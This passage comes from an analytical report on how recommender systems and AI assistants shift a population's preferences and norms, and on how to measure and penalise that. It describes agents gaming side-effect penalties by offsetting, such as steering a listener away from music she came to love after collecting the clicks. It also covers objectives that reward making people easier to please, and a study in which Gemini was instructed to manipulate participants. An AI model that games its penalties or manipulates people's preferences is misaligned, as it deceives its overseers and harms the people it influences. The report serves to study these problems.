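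Hardt and colleagues prove that the Wasserstein distance is never larger than the average individual shift. Pairing each person with themselves is one possible plan for moving the population, and the distance uses the plan that requires the least movement. A limit on individual shifts therefore also limits the change in the distribution, though not always tightly enough to protect variety or a close election. A designer who cares about both individuals and the population needs a penalty for each.

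Research on a different problem already combines the two. A *counterfactual explanation* tells someone the cheapest way to change a decision, such as how much more a rejected loan applicant would need to save. If many people follow such advice, they may end up competing with one another. Ehyaei, Shirali and Samadi (2024), in *Collective Counterfactual Explanations via Optimal Transport*, compare this to a navigation app that sends each driver along the route that looks best for that driver alone. In *Collective Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), they add a model of how populations reach equilibrium and choose the advice $T$ that minimises

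$$\left( \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P^-}\left[ c(x, T(x))^q \right] \right)^{1/q} + \lambda\, D_{\chi^2}\!\left( T_\# P^- \,\|\, P^+ \right)$$

The first term is the effort the advice requires of the people who were turned down, $P^-$. The second measures how far their new distribution, $T_\# P^-$, is from the distribution of people who were already successful, $P^+$. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms. A penalty on preferences could have the same form, with individual shifts in the first term and distance from the joint baseline's distribution in the second. But the method is designed to prevent crowding, so it doesn't specify which distribution of tastes to aim for.

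### Cancelling changes from elsewhere

A system can lower any of these penalties by influencing people less, but it may also be able to lower them by influencing people more. Suppose a popular film raises everyone's taste for metal by 3 points, and the designer's baseline doesn't include the film. A recommender with no effect on taste would receive a penalty of 3. The recommender could reduce the penalty to zero by lowering everyone's taste for metal by 3 points.

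*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows a similar failure in a simulated sushi restaurant. An agent penalised for departures from the starting state takes a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. A baseline that includes the customer's own behaviour removes this incentive. Including the film in the recommender's baseline would do the same, but the designer would have to know how popular the film would have been without the system's recommendations.

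A distribution penalty gives the system more ways to cancel a change. If a thousand folk fans switch to metal on a friend's advice, the system can restore the distribution by turning a thousand other people from metal to folk. The penalty is then zero, even though two thousand people have changed their tastes.

The system might also offset its own useful effects. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. In the baseline the vase breaks, so the agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. A recommender could introduce someone to music she comes to love, collect the clicks, and then steer her away from it.

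But some offsetting is desirable. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* gives the example of an agent that opens a door to go shopping and should close it again so that the wind doesn't knock over a vase. Similarly, a recommender that accidentally spreads a harmful norm should perhaps help to reverse it. The paper calls offsetting an unsolved problem because existing baselines either allow both desirable and undesirable offsetting or prevent both. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* suggests rewarding the agent for as long as the vase stays intact. Applying this to a recommender would require deciding which changes of taste are worth keeping.

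A stepwise baseline avoids offsetting because it penalises each change only once, but it can miss most of the system's influence on a connected population. Suppose people in the linear model respond each week to the previous week's average. Withdrawing the system from everyone for one week lowers their taste for metal by only 2 points that week. The other 8 points of the effect come in later weeks, as people respond to one another.

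Krakovna and colleagues deal with delayed effects by simulating what would happen next with and without the latest action. Simulating ten weeks, including the first, would capture 8.9 of the 10 points. In the threshold model, no length of simulation would help once the norm is established, because the stepwise baseline would already start with 100 people answering messages at night.

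## Can the effect of withdrawing the system from everyone be measured?

A penalty on a whole population's shift can only be as accurate as the estimate of what that population would have been like without the system. Platforms often experiment on their users, but these experiments usually measure the effect of withdrawing the system from one user rather than from everyone. They give the system to randomly chosen users and compare them with the rest, so people in the control group still live among people who have it.

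Suppose a test in the linear model serves a random half of the million users. Tastes for metal rise by 6 points among the users it serves and by 4 among the controls, who pick up the enthusiasm from everyone else. The estimated effect is the difference, 2 points, although serving everyone would raise tastes by 10. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 10.

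Researchers often treat influence between participants as contamination and try to block it. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) tested how comments under Facebook posts affect readers. They worked with Color of Change, an American racial justice organisation, and first advertised its posts to about 135,000 users to collect real comments. They then showed some of the same posts to about a million other people. Some saw no comments, and the rest saw two supportive comments, two opposing ones or one of each. Software hid every new comment so participants couldn't influence one another.

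Opposing comments raised the rate at which people commented, reacted or shared by about 43% compared with no comments, and supportive comments had little effect. In a separate survey experiment, opposing comments made attitudes less progressive and cut donations to the organisation by 7.2%.

Normally, the next readers would have seen the extra comments under the post and perhaps replied. Hiding the comments broke this loop, so the experiment estimated the effect of a fixed comment section. That suits the question Donati and Song asked, and they say their framework takes the comments as given. But a platform that wanted to know how its comment sections affect public opinion would also have to account for the loop. The loop could strengthen the effect if opposing comments attract more opposition, or weaken it if they provoke supporters to reply.

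### Assigning whole groups

An experimenter can observe smaller populations without the system by using *cluster randomisation*. The experimenter divides users into groups whose members mostly influence one another, then provides the system to everyone in some randomly chosen groups and to nobody in the others. The method relies on there being little influence between groups.

An extension of the linear model, made for this report, shows how little it has to be. Suppose a share $c$ of the social influence on each user comes from their own group, and the rest comes from the population at large. Let $g$ be the gap in average taste between served and unserved groups. Members of a served group gain $(1-k)b$ directly, plus $kcg$ because the people around them have also changed. The population at large affects both kinds of group equally, so it drops out:

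$$g = (1-k)\,b + kc\,g \quad\Rightarrow\quad g = \frac{(1-k)\,b}{1-kc}$$

With $k = 0.8$ and $b = 10$, the estimate is correct, at 10, when the groups are perfectly separate. It falls to 7.1 if a tenth of social influence comes from the population at large, and to 5 if a quarter does.

Countries are about the most separate groups of users a platform has. The chat service Discord wanted to measure the effect of voice messages, which need both a sender and a receiver to be useful. Discord's *Measuring Product Impact Without A/B Testing* explains that its testing software couldn't assign whole networks of users to test groups, so the company compared countries instead, expecting most networks to stay within one country or language. It used a *synthetic control*, a weighted mixture of other countries, to estimate what would have happened without voice messages in the country that had them.

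But there are few countries, and they differ for many reasons. The next table compares three tests on the same million users, half of whom get the system. The standard deviation is 20 points for individual tastes and 4 points for the averages of groups and countries. These numbers are illustrative.

| What the test assigns | Social influence from inside the unit | Estimate on average (true effect: 10) | 95% margin of error |
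|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 individual users | none | 2.0 | ±0.1 |
| 1,000 groups of 1,000 | 75% | 5.0 | ±0.5 |
| 20 countries of 50,000 | 95% | 8.3 | ±3.5 |

The most precise test gives the estimate furthest from the true effect. The country test is the closest on average, but a single run could easily give anything from 5 to 12.

Brennan and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the loss of precision. With $N$ users in $C$ equal clusters, the error grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{N/C}$ if users have little effect on one another. For a million users in 1,000 clusters, that is a factor of about 32. The factor in the table is only about 6, because members of the same group still differ a good deal.

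Johari, Li and colleagues (2020) say in *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* that this loss is a large part of why platforms keep using user-level tests. They also cite evidence of the risk, including an auction experiment in which competition between bidders made the estimate wrong by a factor of two. In their own simulations of a lodging market, clusters reduced the bias when the market divided neatly into parts, but not when everything was connected to everything else. Nandy, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), at LinkedIn, warn that cluster experiments lose statistical power as the network between creators and viewers becomes denser. Populations whose members influence each other a lot therefore most need cluster experiments, but are often the hardest to divide.

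Better clusters help a little. Many designs require groups of equal size, which means splitting some real communities, since those differ in size. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) reports that unequal groups, combined with a statistical adjustment, captured interference better with similar or greater power.

### User-level and cluster-level tests side by side

If a platform runs both kinds of test on the same change, the gap between the results indicates how strongly users influence one another. *Network experimentation at scale* recommends such mixed experiments because they can also show afterwards whether using clusters was worthwhile.

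*Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) compares two ways of testing a new sharing strategy. The researchers assigned a fixed portion of users by cluster and the rest individually, then tracked how many were still active after seven days. The cluster-level test showed a clear, statistically significant gain, while the user-level result looked like noise. The researchers attribute the discrepancy to spillover. When a treated user shares something with a control user, both may come back the next day, which narrows the difference between the two groups.

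Still, one significant result and one insignificant one don't prove that the two differ. The strategy also concerned sharing, which depends on users influencing each other, so an ordinary change to a ranking formula might show a much smaller gap.

For recommenders that train on shared data, Brennan and colleagues work out the bias of each design. Recall that $k_{ij}$ measures how much user $j$'s data inform user $i$'s recommendations, and that $\gamma_{01}$ is what a user on the old algorithm gains from the data of a user on the new one. If each cluster has an even chance of getting either algorithm, the bias is roughly

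$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} k_{ij}\,(\gamma_{00} + \gamma_{10} - \gamma_{01} - \gamma_{11})\;\mathbf{1}\{C(i) \neq C(j)\}$$

where $C(i)$ is user $i$'s cluster, and the last factor is 1 for users in different clusters and 0 otherwise. The bias of a user-level test is the same sum without that factor. Putting two similar users into the same cluster removes their contribution to the error.

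They also simulated 100 users choosing among 1,000 items, with ten new items appearing in each of 100 periods. They tested pairs of four algorithms, ranging from random recommendations to an "oracle" with access to each user's actual preferences. They ran each algorithm on all the users at once to find its true performance. In the worst cases, user-level tests exaggerated by nearly a factor of ten how often users took up an algorithm's recommendations.

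Clustering reduced the bias, but two other designs reduced it more in the main comparison. One trains each algorithm only on its own users' data, and the other also divides the items, so that each group of users chooses from its own half. Both designs can create a new bias, because having less data or fewer items worsens some algorithms more than others. Clustering didn't add this bias, though its estimates were less precise.

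The ranking of the designs would probably change if users talked to one another. Dividing the data stops one user's clicks from training another's recommender, but users are still assigned individually, so a control user's friends may have the new algorithm. Brennan and colleagues' simulation has no friendships, so its ranking doesn't account for this influence. Of the three designs, only clustering can contain influence through both training data and friends.

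In the country-level test on a commercial recommender, contamination reached the unchanged countries, but the boosted countries showed almost no corresponding pattern. As with the sleep reminders, such contamination makes the effect of the change look smaller than it was.

*Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (2026) finds that user-level, mixed, cluster and switching designs each work best under different kinds of interference. An experimenter therefore has to know something about how influence spreads before choosing a design.

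### Varying the share served, or the date

A test that serves either everyone or nobody in each group doesn't measure the effects of partial coverage. A *saturation design* gives each group a different share of served users and picks those users at random. In the linear model with separate communities, unserved users would average 0 where nobody has the system, 4 where half the community has it, and 6.4 where 80% has it. The unserved users' results show the indirect effect alone, which neither a user-level test nor a simple cluster test can isolate. The cholera trial that VanderWeele and colleagues discuss worked this way.

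The design assumes that each community behaves like a small copy of the whole population, and the shares of users served have to cover the range that matters. Suppose each community follows the threshold model, with 50 users whom the system can persuade and a threshold of 30. With 20% of a community served, about 10 people adopt the practice. With 40% served, about 20 do. An experimenter who stopped there would project 50 adopters at full coverage, when the true number is 100. Adoption jumps at around 60% coverage, and results from lower shares give no sign of the jump.

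A platform can also use a *staggered rollout*, in which it launches the system in some places before others and compares the early places with those still waiting. This assumes that the two sets of places would otherwise have changed in the same way, and that the system doesn't affect people in the waiting places before it launches there. The wait must also be long enough for the effect to build up, because the comparison ends once the last place has the system. If users in the linear model respond to one another week by week, as before, an early community has gained only 4.9 of the 10 points after three weeks.

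Facebook spread in this way from one American college to the next. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used that expansion to study students' mental health, and Bursztyn and colleagues cite it as evidence that the growth of such platforms can harm well-being. Comparing the effect of Facebook's arrival on a whole campus with the effect of one person quitting would be useful, but the trials in which people quit took place years later, with a different version of Facebook and different measures of well-being. A gap between the two effects could therefore have causes other than social influence.

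*Switchback* designs turn a system on and off for everybody at once. All users then have the same treatment at any given time, but the effects of each period carry over into the next. If a platform in the linear model alternated weekly, tastes would settle at 5.6 points in weeks with the system and 4.4 in weeks without it, a difference of only 1.1. This is even further from the full effect of 10 than the result of the user-level test. Comparing the final weeks of ten-week periods would give about 8, but the company might be unwilling to switch its product off for ten weeks at a time.

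### Projecting from a fitted model

When no group can go entirely without the system, researchers can fit a model to a partial experiment and use it to calculate the full effect. In the linear model with weekly responses, suppose a new platform serves a random half of its users. Users with the system are always 2 points above the others. The overall average rises by 1 point in the first week, 0.8 in the second and 0.64 in the third, so each week's rise is 80% of the last. From the 2-point gap and the 80% ratio, an analyst can calculate that if everyone had the system, the average would rise by 2 points in the first week and eventually by 10 points in total. This is the right answer, and the analyst can reach it without observing a population in which everyone had the system or knowing who influences whom.

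Overman, Shirani and Bayati (2026), in *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems*, extend this idea to platforms where some accounts are AI agents and nobody knows for certain which. They want to know how the average outcome for humans would differ if every account got the treatment instead of none. For each account, they assume a known probability that it belongs to a human, for example from software that detects bots. They then form groups of accounts that differ in their expected share of humans and in how much treatment they received. The average outcome $\nu_t^S$ of group $S$ at time $t$ follows

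$$\nu_t^S = \delta_H q^S + \delta_A(1-q^S) + \left[\tau_H q^S + \tau_A(1-q^S)\right]\pi_t^S + \bar\alpha\,\pi_t + \bar\beta\,\nu_{t-1} + \bar\gamma\,\pi_t\,\nu_{t-1}$$

Here $q^S$ is the group's expected share of humans and $\pi_t^S$ is the share of the group receiving treatment. Humans and AI agents have their own starting levels, $\delta_H$ and $\delta_A$, and their own direct effects, $\tau_H$ and $\tau_A$. The last three terms represent the influence of the rest of the platform through the overall share treated, $\pi_t$, and the previous overall average, $\nu_{t-1}$.

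Comparing groups with more and fewer likely humans separates the two direct effects, and changes over time show the influence of other accounts. Overman and colleagues fit the equation to the groups' averages. They then run it forward twice, once with everyone treated and once with nobody treated, setting $q^S$ to 1 to get the outcomes for humans.

A test of the method used a simulated platform where language models played both the humans and the bots, with different instructions and different amounts of randomness. The treatment showed users "success stories" meant to counteract the bots. The method accurately recovered the true effect on the simulated humans, but real people may not follow the equation as well as the language models playing them did.

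Its main assumption is that every account may affect every other, but that each effect is tiny and varies randomly around an average. This fits poorly for a celebrity with millions of followers, or for a close group of friends who mostly listen to one another. The equation also has no threshold. If it is fitted to a population in which 20 people have adopted a practice, it cannot predict that 30 adopters would lead everyone else to adopt it.

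Some evidence comes from real experiments rather than simulations. *Validating Causal Message Passing Against Network-Aware Methods on Real Experiments* (2026) compares the underlying method, which doesn't use network data, with methods that do, in settings without AI agents. Overman and colleagues cite this as empirical validation. Agreement between the methods supports ignoring the network, but both kinds of method could still be wrong about levels of coverage that no experiment has reached.

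### The price of leaving alone and leaving together

Instead of withdrawing the system from everyone, researchers can sometimes ask people what a world without it would be worth to them. Bursztyn and colleagues' study of American students is still the clearest measurement of a gap between the effects of one person leaving and everyone leaving. On average, the students wanted payment to leave TikTok or Instagram by themselves for four weeks, but would pay for everyone to leave together.

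To find each student's price, the researchers offered a series of choices between keeping the account and deactivating it for a given sum, until they had narrowed the price to a $20 range. A computer would later draw an offer at random, and students would receive it only if it was above their price. A student who exaggerated their price would risk missing an offer they wanted.

Before the collective question, the researchers asked how much students would want to be paid for leaving if everyone else taking part had been asked to leave too. For the collective question, one randomly chosen student would decide for all the participants at the university. The researchers promised to pay the others just enough to make up for their loss, so that the student could decide without worrying about them.

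A second group of students answered the same questions about navigation apps such as Google Maps, which give people much less reason to fear missing out. The first three columns of figures below come from Bursztyn and colleagues' published appendix. The last column is the first minus the third, which gives the implied loss from being the only one without the app.

| App | Price for leaving alone | Price for leaving if others are asked to leave | Value of the app when everyone has it, compared with nobody having it | Implied loss from being the only one without it |
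|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | $55 | $39 | −$24 | $79 |
| Instagram | $47 | $37 | −$6 | $53 |
| Maps | $49 | $41 | $17 | $32 |

Users disagree widely, which the averages don't show. About 60% of TikTok users would pay for everyone to leave, compared with 46% of Instagram users, so most Instagram users would rather keep it. The second column also suggests that if a whole campus quit together, it wouldn't last. About 70% of users on each platform still wanted to be paid to leave even when others were asked to leave too, so they would have a reason to go back.

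Students who didn't use TikTok would pay even more, an average of $65, for others to leave it. This figure measures the app's effect on actual non-users, which the one-user comparison omits. The corresponding figure for Instagram was $39, but it comes from only 25 students.

The maps result supports the main finding because students still valued maps when everyone would lose them, so the questions don't automatically produce negative answers. But the value of maps also fell, by $32, which weakens that support. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that students may dislike large technology companies, digital products in general, or other people's use of their phones. They randomly assigned students to the Instagram or the maps questions, and the fall was $21 larger for Instagram, a statistically significant difference. That $21 is the best estimate of the effect specific to social media, and it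 is less than half of Instagram's total fall of $53.

If all of the $32 came from such attitudes, and they applied equally to the other apps, removing their effect would leave TikTok worth about $8 and Instagram about $26 with everyone included. The sign would no longer change, but a sizeable gap between the two comparisons would remain. This correction is this report's own check, and it may be too large, because some of the loss for maps may be real. A person without directions is worse off when friends assume that everybody has them.

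The scales could also have caused part of the gap. Anyone can leave a platform for free, so nobody could state a negative price for leaving on their own. Bursztyn and colleagues tested this by assigning a value of −$210 to everyone who had asked for no payment. The average prices for leaving on one's own were still positive, at $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram.

A harder problem is that students may not have believed the mass deactivation would happen. It never did, because the researchers didn't recruit the required two-thirds of students at any university, and they acknowledge that their approach may come close to deception. In the Instagram survey, students gave it a 45% chance on average. Those who put the chance above the median would pay $19 for everyone to leave, while the more doubtful half valued keeping Instagram at $4. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that, because of doubt,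 their estimates understated how much students wanted everyone to leave. However, these beliefs weren't randomly assigned, and students who wanted a mass deactivation may have been more inclined to expect one.

When asked directly, 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without the app, compared with the 60% who would pay for everyone to leave it for four weeks. Users may find a shared four-week break more attractive than a world without TikTok. The experiment also concerned only four weeks on one campus, while people elsewhere kept using the app. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) think that the effect probably extends beyond college students but that its size will differ.

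Two related studies suggest that the gap isn't limited to one survey. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* describes an experiment, run while the United States was considering a TikTok ban, that compared one person losing TikTok with everyone losing it. Other social apps gained more value when everyone lost it. This is close to the comparison that Facebook's history can't provide, which would measure the same outcome under individual and collective withdrawal. Bursztyn, Fasnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Non-User Externalities*, surveyed 25 product markets and found that harm to non-users is common and pressures them to adopt the product.

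All of these studies measure how much people value a platform, not how it changed their preferences. A student can imagine a month without TikTok and put a price on it, but the listener can't say what music she would love if her friends had never heard of the band, because she would be judging by the tastes she has now. To learn how a system changes preferences, researchers would need to withdraw or withhold it from a whole community and observe what its members choose.

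### When nobody is left untreated

Studies of this effect need a community that doesn't yet have the system, and such communities are disappearing. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues quote a figure of 5.24 billion active social media users by late 2025. The people who still don't use social media are unusual, and they live among people who do. A company can compare two versions of a system by giving them to different countries, but that shows only how their effects differ, because any effect they share cancels out.

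Withdrawing an established system from a whole country wouldn't show what its population would have been like if the system had never arrived, either. Norms and tastes can outlast the system that shaped them, and the country would keep importing what people elsewhere had made for the system. The experiment would still help a government or company decide whether to switch the system off.

A company has its best chance of measuring this effect at launch, when it can withhold the system from several whole regions for as long as it is willing to wait. After that, the only data on people without the system comes from old records. Those records describe a population with different films, politics and prices, and the comparison gets worse every year as more things change for other reasons. They also describe people whom earlier systems had already influenced. A baseline for AI assistants taken from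 before ChatGPT, for example, would consist of people who had spent a decade with recommender feeds.

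## Should every collective shift count against the system that caused it?

Even if a developer measured the full effect and found that its system had raised a whole population's taste for metal by 10 points, the developer would still have to decide whether that shift was a harm. A penalty on distance from a joint baseline treats the shift as a harm, because it penalizes every departure from that baseline.

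### For and against counting all of it

The best reason to count every collective shift is that nobody can opt out of a shared norm. In the threshold model, a user who refuses the system still ends up answering work messages at night, because everyone around her does. The usual defence of influential products, that nobody has to use them, therefore covers only the direct effect. Counting every shift also means the developer doesn't have to decide which tastes and norms are good, a decision few people would want to leave to a company.

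But societies have always changed through shared media, and many of those changes are welcome. The audio drama in Oaxaca seems to have made violence against women less acceptable. A penalty based on distance would treat that drama the same as one that made such violence more acceptable by the same amount.

A strict penalty also protects whatever norms exist at launch, even if decades of advertising produced them. Established norms tend to sustain themselves, so although a no-system baseline allows norms to change, it often stays near its starting point, and the system is penalized for shifting norms away from it.

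A supporter could reply that a penalty discourages shifts without forbidding them, so a system could still cause a shift whose benefits outweighed the penalty. But in an objective like the 2022 penalty, those benefits are measured by engagement. The shifts that survived training would be those that earned the most clicks for their size, and the shift produced by a campaign against domestic violence might not be among them.

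A middle position would count only the shifts that a system causes by manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), defines manipulation as influence that circumvents a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion offers evidence and lets the person weigh it. The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro argue for one side of questions about public policy, finance or health. In one condition, they told it to use manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone.

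In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's responses in the first condition contained a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8% in the second. Yet the two conditions did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's beliefs, and both changed them more than a set of written cards did. A rule against manipulative methods would protect people's reasoning, which matters in itself, but it might do little to limit how far a population's views move. It also wouldn't prevent the loss of variety that occurs when many people take ideas from the same source.

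It therefore makes sense to measure all of a system's collective influence but penalise only some of it. Someone then has to judge which shifts are bad, and their judgement may depend on preferences that the system has already changed.

### Whose preferences decide?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for a single person. Several of its authors also proposed the 2022 penalty. In the paper, a person's *cognitive state* $\theta$ includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates what the AI does. Each state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change the person's state.

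In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He objects to the first exposure and scores it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later exposure at +100. If the system adds up Bob's scores, the total is positive from the third exposure onwards. The original Bob would want the system never to show him such material, while the later Bob would want it always to. The paper calls a situation *normatively ambiguous* when no policy is best by all the preferences a person could come to have.

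The table lists the eight objectives that the paper compares.

| Objective | Preferences that judge the AI's actions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | Those the person has at the end | Rewards any influence that wins the person over |
| Initial | Those the person had at the start | Can lock them in and block legitimate changes of mind |
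| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on improving them further, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time | Those of each moment, provided they follow their natural course | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Can still reward clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
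| Unambiguously desirable | Every set the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

The 2022 penalty and path-specific objectives both rely on natural shifts. The paper adapts a case from Parfit to show how this can go wrong. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. Left alone, he never tries to become one. An AI that served his natural preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would be miserable.

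The last objective is the most cautious about harm. It accepts a policy $\pi$ only if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward as judged from state $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that no other can improve on for one state without doing worse for another. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes.

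Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are impractically cautious. Their examples are tiny and show only that each objective can fail, not how often. They also point out that people generally help one another acceptably without having settled the question.

### From one person to a population

The 2024 paper suggests that the same model could represent a collective, with the changing reward function standing for its combined preferences, but leaves this to future work. The extension below is this report's own.

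The cautious objective becomes more cautious when applied to a population, because everyone affected would have to prefer the system to its absence, both as they are and as they might become. If each of a million people independently has a one-in-a-million chance of objecting, there is a 63% chance that at least one objects, which is enough to block the policy. In Oaxaca, a violent husband who wanted his neighbours to keep quiet could have vetoed the drama.

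A majority rule would remove that veto, but a system that can change preferences can create its own majority. Carroll and colleagues find this problem in a 2013 proposal by Parkes and Procaccia for collective decisions over time. The best policy under that proposal may begin with actions that everyone dislikes, if they bring people's later preferences into agreement. The same problem arises in Bob's case, but a whole town's earlier preferences are harder to restore than his because each resident's new opinion helps to sustain everyone else's.

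A population makes the judgement easier in one respect. Bob can't live both lives, but two similar communities can live with and without a system, and researchers can ask people in each about both ways of living. If both communities prefer the change, that is good evidence for it. If each prefers what it has, they really disagree, and more data won't settle it. On balance, though, the trade-off is worse for a population than for one person, because disagreement grows with the number of people and a system can manufacture agreement among them.

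### When something else fills the gap

All these judgements compare the system with its absence, but people who lost a feed would do something else with their time. Carroll and colleagues note that the baselines in research on how social media amplifies content include a chronological feed, a different recommender, random recommendations and no platform at all. The choice of baseline matters most when everyone loses the system, because other platforms, advertisers and broadcasters would hardly notice one user leaving but would compete for the attention of millions who left at once.

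Suppose a rival would have taken over and raised everyone's taste for metal by 7 points. The original system's influence is then 10 points compared with an empty market, but only 3 compared with the likely replacement.

The replacement baseline suits a government deciding whether to ban a product, but it is a poor measure of responsibility. If two companies sell nearly identical systems, each can say that the other would have caused the same shift, so both score zero while the population moves by 10 points. The empty baseline avoids this, but it can count a change against one company even if the change would have happened anyway. A fairer method would compare the world with all such systems to a world with none and divide the difference among the companies.

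### Two assistants and one norm

Responsibility for a shift is hardest to divide when either of two systems would have caused it alone. Suppose two assistants, A and B, serve the 100 users in the threshold model, and each persuades a different 35 people to answer work messages at night. Either group is large enough to bring in everyone else, so withdrawing one assistant would not change the outcome.

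Under the usual legal test of causation, a defendant's act caused an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened *but for* that act. By that test, neither assistant caused the norm. The next table compares the test with Shapley shares, which average a company's effect over every order in which the companies could withdraw.

| People persuaded by A and B | Adopters lost if only A withdraws | Adopters lost if only B withdraws | Shapley shares of A and B |
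|---|---|---|---|
| 35 and 35 | 0 | 0 | 50 and 50 |
| 20 and 20 | 80 | 80 | 50 and 50 |
| 35 and 5 | 95 | 0 | 97.5 and 2.5 |

In the second row, neither assistant could have tipped the norm alone, so under the but-for test each is responsible for 80 adopters out of 100. The companies' influence is the same in the first two rows, but the test assigns them no responsibility in the first and responsibility for a total of 160 adopters in the second.

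Another legal approach counts something as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that would have been enough to produce the outcome. By this test, both assistants caused the norm in the first two rows, and only A did in the third. This matches most people's intuitions better, but it gives only a yes or no answer, which isn't enough to set the size of a penalty.

Shapley shares supply the amount, and they always add up to 100. This makes them better suited to dividing a charge than to assigning blame, since two arsonists who burn down a house together are each guilty of the whole fire. The shares also shrink as more companies join in. If people used ten companies' assistants and any one of them would have tipped the norm, each share would be 10, and a charge large enough to deter a single company might deter none of the ten once it was split among them.

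The but-for test is still useful for choosing a remedy. In the first row, it correctly implies that a regulator who stopped only one assistant would achieve nothing. Calculating the shares requires estimating the outcome for every combination of companies, or 32 combinations for five companies. No company can see how its rivals' users behave, so the work would probably fall to a regulator or a shared research body.

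### Who could authorise a collective shift?

If some collective shifts are acceptable, someone has to accept them on the population's behalf. Each user can consent to an assistant's effects on themselves, but not on other people. Requiring everyone's consent would again let any one person veto a shift.

A vote avoids the veto, but its timing matters. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whose work Carroll and colleagues discuss, suggests that a nudge is acceptable if the person approves of it both before and after. For a population, that could mean one vote before launch and another some years later. The first would prevent a system from gaining approval only by changing people's preferences, and the second would let people reject a change they regretted. This approach is biased towards existing norms. For example, a town where most people accepted domestic violence could vote down a campaign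 against it.

Votes can also change the preferences they measure, as the polls in the experiment with 20-person societies suggest. The wording of the question matters too. The American students were much keener on a shared four-week break from TikTok than on a world without it.

A deliberative panel of randomly chosen residents could study evidence that few voters would read, and it could include people who don't use the system. But its members would become better informed than the people they represent, who might reject their conclusions. Such a panel seems better suited to advising on a decision than to making it.

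Regulators have a legal mandate and can act across several companies at once. But a government that could approve changes in its citizens' preferences would have a powerful tool for propaganda, so it is safer to let regulators refuse a shift than to let them commission one.

Developers now make most of these decisions by default, whenever they choose a baseline or the weight of a penalty. They know the most about their systems, so they should supply the evidence. But because they profit from the result, they have the weakest claim to give the approval.

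### What European rules cover

European law deals with some collective influence, but it doesn't count every shift. The EU AI Act, in the wording adopted in 2024 and set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, bans certain manipulative systems. The ban applies if a system:

- uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- is meant to change the behaviour of "a person or a group of persons" substantially, or does so, by making them noticeably less able to choose on an informed basis;
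- leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made; and
- causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

The ban can therefore cover harm to people who never used the system. But it wouldn't cover a norm that spread as a side effect of accurate recommendations, because that involves no manipulative technique. The third condition is also a but-for test, so if two assistants used the same banned technique, each company might argue that people would have made the same decision without its product. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* interprets the ban's aim as protecting individuals' ability to make autonomous decisions. That aim fits a rule about impaired choices better than one about drift across a whole society.

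The Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, comes closer to covering effects on the population as a whole. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services every year and to reduce them. These risks include negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public health. A risk can count even if no one was manipulated, but the Act doesn't prescribe a counterfactual baseline, so companies have considerable freedom in deciding how much of a change to attribute to themselves. The Act also requires them to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. A user who switches to that version can still be influenced through people who haven't switched.

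The EU has a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to meet their duties under the AI Act for the most advanced general-purpose models. Its safety chapter, available as Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The definition covers the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting either "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". The words "strategic" and "targeting" seem to exclude accidental drift. Signatories must also look for other risks to society as a whole, including risks to democratic processes, and drift could be one of these.

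The code requires a full assessment before release and monitoring afterwards. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. In the linear model with weekly responses, even an evaluation that gave the system to an entire population would find only 5.9 of the 10 points after four weeks. Monitoring after release is therefore a more promising way to find collective effects. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of signatories has discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios.

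### What developers test

Google DeepMind's tests for manipulation measure effects on participants. Akbulut and colleagues, whose study sets out the methods behind the company's assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, tested 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each person in the AI conditions chatted with the model alone. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that this "only partially addresses" manipulation of groups or whole societies. Google DeepMind's (2026) warning threshold for manipulation likewise concerns changes in belief and behaviour in "direct human-AI interactions". Even these direct effects may not carry over from one population to another, because the study's results differed between countries, particularly between India and the other two.

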